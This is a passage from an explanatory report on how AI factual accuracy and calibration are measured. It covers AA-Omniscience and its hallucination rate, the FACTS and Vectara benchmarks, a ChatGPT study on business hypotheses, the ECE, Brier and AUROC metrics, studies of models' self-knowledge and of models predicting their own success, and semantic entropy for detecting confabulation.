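| Apr 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 33 | 29% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 25% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 24% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 7% |

Much of the improvement has come from models declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered hardly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave about half as many wrong answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives 9 fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check every answer, though someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1.

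The two November 2026 rows come from a different version of the test. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that no longer separated the models because most got them right, and it now lists 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company warns that most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. Fable 5.1, which scored 43 on the old set, is an exception. Small gaps don't mean much on either version. In September, GPT-6 Astra was one point ahead of Fable 5.1, but with 6,000 questions, chance differences in which questions are included can shift a score by about a point.

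### Why the "hallucination rate" misleads

AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate, which press reports often quote. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly or abstained on. It measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. It differs from both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the attempted-error rate.

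Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of 100 questions, the model failed to answer 46 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those 46, or about 40. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, which can't be right, because the two percentages would then add up to 142%.

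Ranking models by hallucination rate can also mislead most users. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, among the lowest of any model. But it got only 16% of the questions right, and 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5 also gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 on the same set, but its hallucination rate was about 63% because it got 65 right. When Haiku gave an answer, it was wrong 58% of the time, compared with 25% for Fable 5. The lowest rate in August 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The simplest way for a model to get a rate that low is to attempt very few questions.

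Artificial Analysis uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This addresses part of Kalai and colleagues' complaint, since a prominent leaderboard now deducts points for bluffing. But the formula can fail to reward a model for learning. If a model with Fable 5.1's results (68 right, 22 wrong, 10 unanswered) learned to answer one of the unanswered questions correctly, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% (22/32) to 71% (22/31). The two changes nearly cancel, so the index would barely change. The net score doesn't have this problem.

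### Tests that supply the facts

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model remembers, but many people use chatbots with a document or a search engine, and other benchmarks cover those uses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google. The Parametric test covers factual recall without outside help, Search covers answers that a model finds with a search tool, Grounding covers answers based on a supplied document, and Multimodal covers answers about images. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs all the evaluations and keeps some of the questions private. The main score is the average accuracy over the four tests.

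In late 2025 the best models were wrong about a third of the time on this suite, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary. Some of those failures may be abstentions, because an accuracy score treats declining to answer the same as answering falsely. The average also combines different kinds of failure. A model that scored 90% on Grounding and 50% on Multimodal would average the same on those two tests as a model that scored 70% on both, but the first would suit a lawyer summarising contracts better.

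Grounding is the oldest part of the suite. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its original form, with 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance and inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The model must write a detailed answer using only the document it is given. Three other models then judge whether the response does what the user asked and whether the document supports it. The first check prevents a model from scoring well with a vague reply that is faithful only because it contains almost nothing. In the early results, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%.

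Vectara's leaderboard measures something similar, the share of summaries containing material that the original document does not support. On 16 October 2025 the best model, AntGroup's Finix S1-32B, had a rate of 0.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 16.4% of the examples in FACTS. At least some of the gap comes from the tasks, because a model has more chances to go wrong in a detailed answer from a long legal or medical document than in a short summary of a short text. Responses also fail FACTS if they don't do what the user asked, which Vectara's rate doesn't count as a hallucination.

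Vectara's error rates for summarising are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's systems were at about 3% in 2023 and the leading models were below 1% in October 2025, but AlixPartners gives 3% to 14% for the best models in 2026. A change in the documents or the checking is a more likely explanation than the best models becoming several times worse at summarising.

### The Washington State University study

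*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) also has the features of a benchmark, with a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a repeated procedure. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. They put each one to ChatGPT ten times in identical words and marked an answer right if it matched the result in the article. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, both free versions of ChatGPT according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

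GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, but 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original research had not supported. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, with 76.5% and 13.6%. Both models answered "true" to nearly every hypothesis.

The widely reported 60% is the 80% accuracy adjusted for guessing: (80 − 50) / (100 − 50). HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* reported this as "about 60% better than random guessing". That is also true, since 80 is 60% more than 50, but the two calculations agree only because the chance level is 50%. If each question had four options, an accuracy of 80% would be 220% better than guessing, and the corrected score would be 73%. The article also describes the result as a "D" grade, as if ChatGPT had got 60% of the questions right, and its headline mentions medical claims although every hypothesis came from a business journal.

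The correction is too generous. Cicek and colleagues attribute it to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, but it assumes that guesses are split evenly, whereas kappa calculates chance agreement from how common each label is in both sets. At most about 24% of the hypotheses can have been unsupported, and ChatGPT said "true" more than 85% of the time, so its answers would have matched the correct ones on roughly three-quarters of the hypotheses by chance. Kappa calculated from the published percentages is therefore at most about 0.23, not 0.60. The study shows that these two models could barely tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, a worse result than the "D" in the headlines.

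GPT-5 mini got 72.9% of the hypotheses right on all ten attempts, and press reports gave this figure, rounded to 73%, as its consistency. But it got another 13.9% wrong on all ten, which is just as consistent, so the study's own figure for consistency in 2025 is the sum of the two, 86.8%. Most of the errors were repeated on every attempt, so asking again would not have exposed them.

Cicek and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's accuracy varied with the type of hypothesis. Out of ten attempts, it was right 9.3 times on average for mediation hypotheses (one thing affects another through a third), 8.2 times for simple effects and 7.4 times for moderation hypotheses (the size of an effect depends on something else). They conclude that the model has difficulty with conditional reasoning, which may be true. But a model that nearly always answers "true" would produce the same pattern without any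 reasoning if researchers find support for mediation hypotheses more often than for moderation hypotheses.

The answer key is also less reliable than those of the other benchmarks. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a supported hypothesis may not be true and an unsupported one may not be false. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and ChatGPT would then be marked wrong for a correct answer. The 16.4% may therefore understate its performance, though by how much is unclear. The researchers say that informal trials with other chatbots gave similar results, but they formally tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini.

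### From a benchmark score to a user's error rate

Benchmarks are good for comparing models under fixed conditions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro to the same kind of question with the same prompt. But rankings vary by subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 ranked first in business, and Grok 4 ranked first in health and science. General ability also predicted rankings poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, beat the newer and generally more capable Kimi K2 Thinking because Llama guessed less.

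A model's error rate on a benchmark doesn't apply to a user's own questions, because those weren't selected for difficulty. Suppose a model gets 22% of benchmark-level questions wrong and 1% of everyday ones. If one in twenty of the user's questions is at benchmark level, the user will see an error rate of about 2%. If half are, the rate will be 11.5%. The benchmark measures only the 22%, and the user usually doesn't know the error rate on everyday questions or what share of their own questions are at benchmark level.

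Accuracy could also depend on the length of the answer requested. Questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience require a single name, date or number, while users often ask for several paragraphs. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes a direct test of this, in which a model answers five factual questions separately, then all five in one long query, and the accuracy of the answers is compared. If a model can give the right date when asked for it alone but gives the wrong one in the middle of an essay, its score on short questions will overstate how reliable its essays are.

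Developers might also train a model on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or because the questions have spread online. For this reason, Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that models had memorised the public questions.

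Graders also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues told their grading model to count "100.2 million" as right when the key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly right when the key has 28 million. Changing the grader can also change scores even when the models being tested stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores in its Intelligence Index rose slightly in August when it upgraded its grading models. Published tables can contain errors too. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, although the rate had been 48% at launch. The 0% was probably a missing value.

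Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how low a measured error rate can go. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the key. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the key was wrong, so a model that knew everything would score about 97%. This hardly matters for o4-mini, which got 75% wrong, but it matters a great deal for the best current models. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 5 wrong answers per 100 on AA-Omniscience, and if 3% of that key were wrong too, nearly 2 of those 5 could be mistakes in the key.

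## Experiments on whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Abstaining gives users only a crude warning, because a model either answers or doesn't. Users could learn much more from a confidence between 0% and 100% for each answer, if it matched the model's accuracy. To check whether it does, researchers collect a confidence for every answer on a test and compare it with whether the answer was correct.

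### Where the numbers come from

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. The model then writes, for example, "C, 85%". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and models have picked up human habits of writing numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked six chat models for their confidence, and 91% of the replies were multiples of 5%.

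Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can use those instead. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability of the token "C" can serve as the model's confidence in C. This fails if the model writes out its reasoning first, because once it has written "therefore the answer is C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. It also works badly for open questions, where "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

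For open questions, researchers can have the model grade its own answer. They show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probabilities of the possible replies. Xie and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 60%, "No" has 20% and other words share the rest, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. (Other methods compare repeated answers to the same question or read the model's internal states.)

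### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over the groups, where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so many studies also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

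The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, while giving 50% to every answer scores 0.25. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so a model with easier questions or better knowledge will get a lower Brier score even if its calibration is no better.

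AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 60%. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

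These scores can give completely different results. For example, three models might each answer 100 questions and get 85 right. Model A gives every answer 85% confidence. Model B gives 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones. Model C gives 95% to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 45% to the other 20, of which 9 are right.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 20 least confident answers |
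|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 85% | 0 | 0.128 | 0.50 | 3 of 15 (picked at random) |
| B: 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 0.134 | 0.135 | 1.00 | 15 of 15 |
| C: 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.088 | 0.81 | 11 of 15 |

Model B has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score but the only perfect AUROC. A lookup table built from its past results could repair its calibration, whereas no relabelling of Model A's answers will separate the right ones from the wrong ones. (Model B's ECE also depends on the grouping. The 0.134 comes from putting 95% and 99% in the same group, and separate groups would give 0.151.)

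### "Mostly know what they know"

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering. They found that the probabilities the models assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were correct.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), working mainly with base models of up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice tests with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to the options matched their accuracy well, even on LogiQA, a hard logic test, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

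Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both fell when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the model chose that option too rarely. Comparing four concrete options is easier than deciding whether any of them is right, and chatbot users rarely provide four options with their questions.

The team then had the models judge whether their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and passage-completion questions were right, and called the resulting confidence P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 examples from the same test, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-weight model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking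 about one of them helped further, though less for long answers such as programs.

A third experiment tested whether a model can predict, before answering, if it will get a question right. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model and counted the right ones. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer, although the model had been trained only on questions without documents.

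The version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on Python programming, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on completing passages, where it gave low confidence to nearly everything. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and passages together raised the AUROC on school mathematics to 0.75, although school mathematics was not in the training. So the models had learned something general, but their confidence could work on one subject and fail on another.

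It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge, because a model could get a good AUROC by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but not a lot.

The "mostly" in the paper's title therefore depends on conditions most users don't meet: base models, lettered options or solved examples, and familiar kinds of questions. Chatbots have been through post-training, which can change their calibration.

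### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test of this on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The models' calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities. In a two-way choice, this change turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. It leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so the training seems to have exaggerated a useful signal rather than destroyed it. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

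Xie and colleagues measured calibration in five open models from 2024 and 2025, all small by current standards. Across seven tests of reading, common sense, news classification, school mathematics and trivia, average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and average ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. The models' confidence scores separated right from wrong answers fairly well but were too extreme. When Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba, rated its own trivia answers, the lowest-ranked fifth got about 0% confidence, though 19% of them were right. Answers in the middle of the ranking got almost 100%, though only about half were right.

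To fix this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B further on examples from the same seven tests, including some of its own answers labelled as correct or incorrect. They compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and DPO (training on pairs of better and worse responses), each with the same data and 1,600 training steps.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
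| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best. After it, answers in the middle of the trivia ranking got confidences of 46% to 64% and were right 44% to 64% of the time. AUROC also rose, which adjusting the temperature could not have done for a yes-or-no judgement.

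The new confidences were also more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do so only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, nearly all the confidences were close to 0% or 100%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions with lookups from 25% to 31%. After the repair, a threshold of 70% led to lookups for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for every question.

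Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the "before" row is not a clean baseline. DPO reduced AUROC, with the largest drop on school mathematics, from 0.77 to 0.63. That drop may have come more from the training pairs than from the method, because the "worse" response in each mathematics pair was blank. Fine-tuning succeeded on the same kinds of questions it was trained on, but Kadavath and colleagues' results with P(IK) suggest that calibration learned this way may not carry over to new kinds.

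### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California, preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses before seeing the results. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

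Each model stated its confidence on six sets of questions. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, and SciQ has science questions. Two more sets came from the reading section of the SAT and the logic section of the LSAT, the American admission tests for college and law school. For HaluEval, the model got a ready-made answer, true about half the time, and had to give the probability that it was correct. The sixth set, LifeEval, was new.

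Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which is the same 9-point gap. Averages over the eleven models show that the gap varied widely between sets.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
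| SAT reading | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT logic | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. It can arise simply because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model with 97% accuracy also has little room for overconfidence.

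The models behind these averages differed widely. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in answers of which only 52% were true, so it endorsed nearly every answer it was shown. o3 averaged 54% on the same answers and had an ECE of 0.02. The LSAT result deserves some caution because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the set from 230 to 86.

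The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks at what age he will die. The model names an age and gives the probability that the true age lies within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of it. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the right probability. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r*, it is

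Σ *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

where *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age *i* and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches it dies at that age. The table thus gives an exact probability for each guess, and no one has to judge how hard a question is.

The same models were overconfident or underconfident depending only on the margin. With a margin of 1 year, their stated confidence was 34%, while the true probability averaged 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

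Reasoning models' stated confidence was much more accurate than chat models', with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against 0.15. Their guesses were hardly better, averaging a 54% probability of being right against the chat models' 53%, and the best possible average was 57%. Their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence whatever the margin.

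Some of this advantage may come from memory. An automated check found strong signs that the model had used specific figures from the life tables in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of replies from o3. But the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no such signs and still had lower ECEs (0.04 and 0.06) than any chat model. The reasoning models were also generally newer or larger than the chat models, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

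LifeEval tests a model's confidence about when a person will die, and the model can work out that uncertainty from population statistics. A user asking for a date or a derivation, however, needs to know how far to trust the model's own knowledge. Reasoning helped less consistently with confidence of this kind. On BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 99% confidence and was right 85% of the time, while o3 stated 83% and was right 86%.

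### Calibration on harder and newer tests

The hard-easy effect predicts large calibration errors on difficult benchmarks, and researchers have found them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asked each model for an answer and a confidence, then computed a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure resembles ECE but squares the gap in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. All the models it tested in early 2025 had low accuracy and high calibration error. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues noted that most models still had calibration errors above 70%. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and got 15% right would have an error of 75%.

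Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. As with Model A, a user learns little from this confidence because it hardly varies, and here it is also too high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

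ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some need mental simulation or precise calculation. Others ask for something that few could recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, or that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, with 0.367, mostly because it was very confident of wrong answers about physical scenes and quotations.

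Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. The researchers describe Opus as the best-calibrated model, but a low Brier score can also come from accuracy or discrimination, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Overconfidence is common in these studies but not universal.

The researchers could test the effect of reasoning more cleanly with GPT-5 than with LifeEval, because they could vary the effort setting of a single model. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. More reasoning helped up to a point, though part of the gain could have come from better answers rather than better-calibrated confidence.

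### Predicting success before trying

In most of these tests the model already has an answer when it gives its confidence, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, needs to predict beforehand whether it can do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and then attempt them. The prompt described failure after a positive prediction as "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

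A second experiment offered the model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, with a nominal $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within the model's ability. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

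Each model accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a fairly steady threshold and declined the rest, with some aversion to risk. But the stated chances were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance on each of five tasks, of which it can solve four, and a 70% chance on each of another five, of which it can solve one. It accepts all ten and breaks even. If it stated 80% and 20% instead, it would accept only the first five and earn $3. The ranking of the tasks, and therefore the AUROC, is the same in both cases, so a model can discriminate well and still earn less because it is poorly calibrated.

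Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling the tasks apart. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even though half the tasks were beyond them and the prompt told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. (For most models, the tasks were ones that every model had solved or every model had failed, so a sense of general difficulty would have been enough to profit.)

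In the third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software, using up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. This is the opposite of the LifeEval result, perhaps because no table or formula gives a model's chance of fixing a particular bug.

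The gap is even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. Over the next three weeks, the model attempted the remaining 87 with access to the web, software and other copies of itself to review its work. It had given itself an average 62% chance of success on each, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it found 9.

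Nine new results in three weeks is impressive, though some of the computer-checked proofs assume certain geometric facts. The model's stated confidences were terrible forecasts. Their ECE was 0.51, and their Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a flat 50% would have scored. But they were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems where its confidence was at least 75% (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the problems that received the highest confidence, but not to treat the percentages as chances of success.

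Two features of the study limit these conclusions. First, the model chose problems it thought it could solve, which favours problems whose chances of being solved it overestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller on problems someone else had chosen. Second, the AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about 0.52 to 0.91, and the interval should be wider still because some of the solutions were to closely related problems.

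### Comparisons with people

People are overconfident too, so a poor score for a model doesn't mean a person would do better. Barkan and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite experiments by Trent Cash and colleagues with trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's, or better. They also cite Chenjun Xu and colleagues, who found that models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

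*GRACE* (2025) compared people with models on questions that reveal their clues one at a time, so a player has to decide when there is enough evidence to answer. The top human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models, and remained so as more clues made the questions easier.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave their 200 questions to one volunteer, with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer got 70.5% right, well below the 82.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.105 and 0.103. The volunteer made up for weaker answers with more informative confidence. Giving 70.5% to every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's judgement of individual answers cut the score in half. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its judgement cut that by 28%. (The volunteer's results by category average 66%, not 70.5%,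 but the lower figure would only strengthen the comparison.) One person is a very small sample, and much of the advantage could come from recognising which of the four types of question was which.

A user reading a chatbot's answer has to judge from its wording whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared GPT-3.5's confidence in its multiple-choice answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the model's explanations. The model's confidence had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.75. The readers' confidence had an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.59, not far above chance. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the readers' ECE fell to 0.15 and their AUROC rose to 0.69.

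## Experiments on detecting errors from repeated answers and internal states

Researchers have looked for better warnings of error than the confidence number a model writes when asked. They can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or they can read the model's internal states, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Anyone can repeat a question to any chatbot, but reading internal states requires the model's weights. The developers of the leading chatbots keep those private, so most of the evidence on internal states comes from small open models.

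### Semantic entropy

The standard method for comparing answers is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in Nature. It targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model could answer differently if asked again. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

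The program first draws several answers to the same question, usually ten, with enough randomness for them to differ. It then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. (Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make these judgements.) Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

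Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. The main version calculates it from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples and works about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers about sotorasib are G12C, three are G12D and one is G12V. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. With ten samples, entropy ranges from 0, when all answers agree, to ln 10 = 2.30, when all differ.

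| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Target of sotorasib | 6 G12C, 3 G12D, 1 G12V | 0.90 |
| Birthday of a private person | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Question with a popular wrong answer | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

The grouping matters because a program that compared exact wordings would give the first question an entropy of 2.30, the same as the invented birthdays. But the grouping can also go wrong. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the program put them in different groups and raised a false alarm. Even when high entropy correctly signals that a model is unreliable on a question, a particular answer can still be right, as the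 most common one is in the sotorasib example.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations, its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.69, and having the model grade its own answer averaged 0.70. The models are now old, but the result hardly varied between model families or sizes.

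Long texts need an extra step because two biographies of one person can cover different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, split them into 150 claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. This also worked better than asking the model whether the claim was true. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older method, SelfCheckGPT, which samples whole answers and looks for sentences that the other samples contradict.

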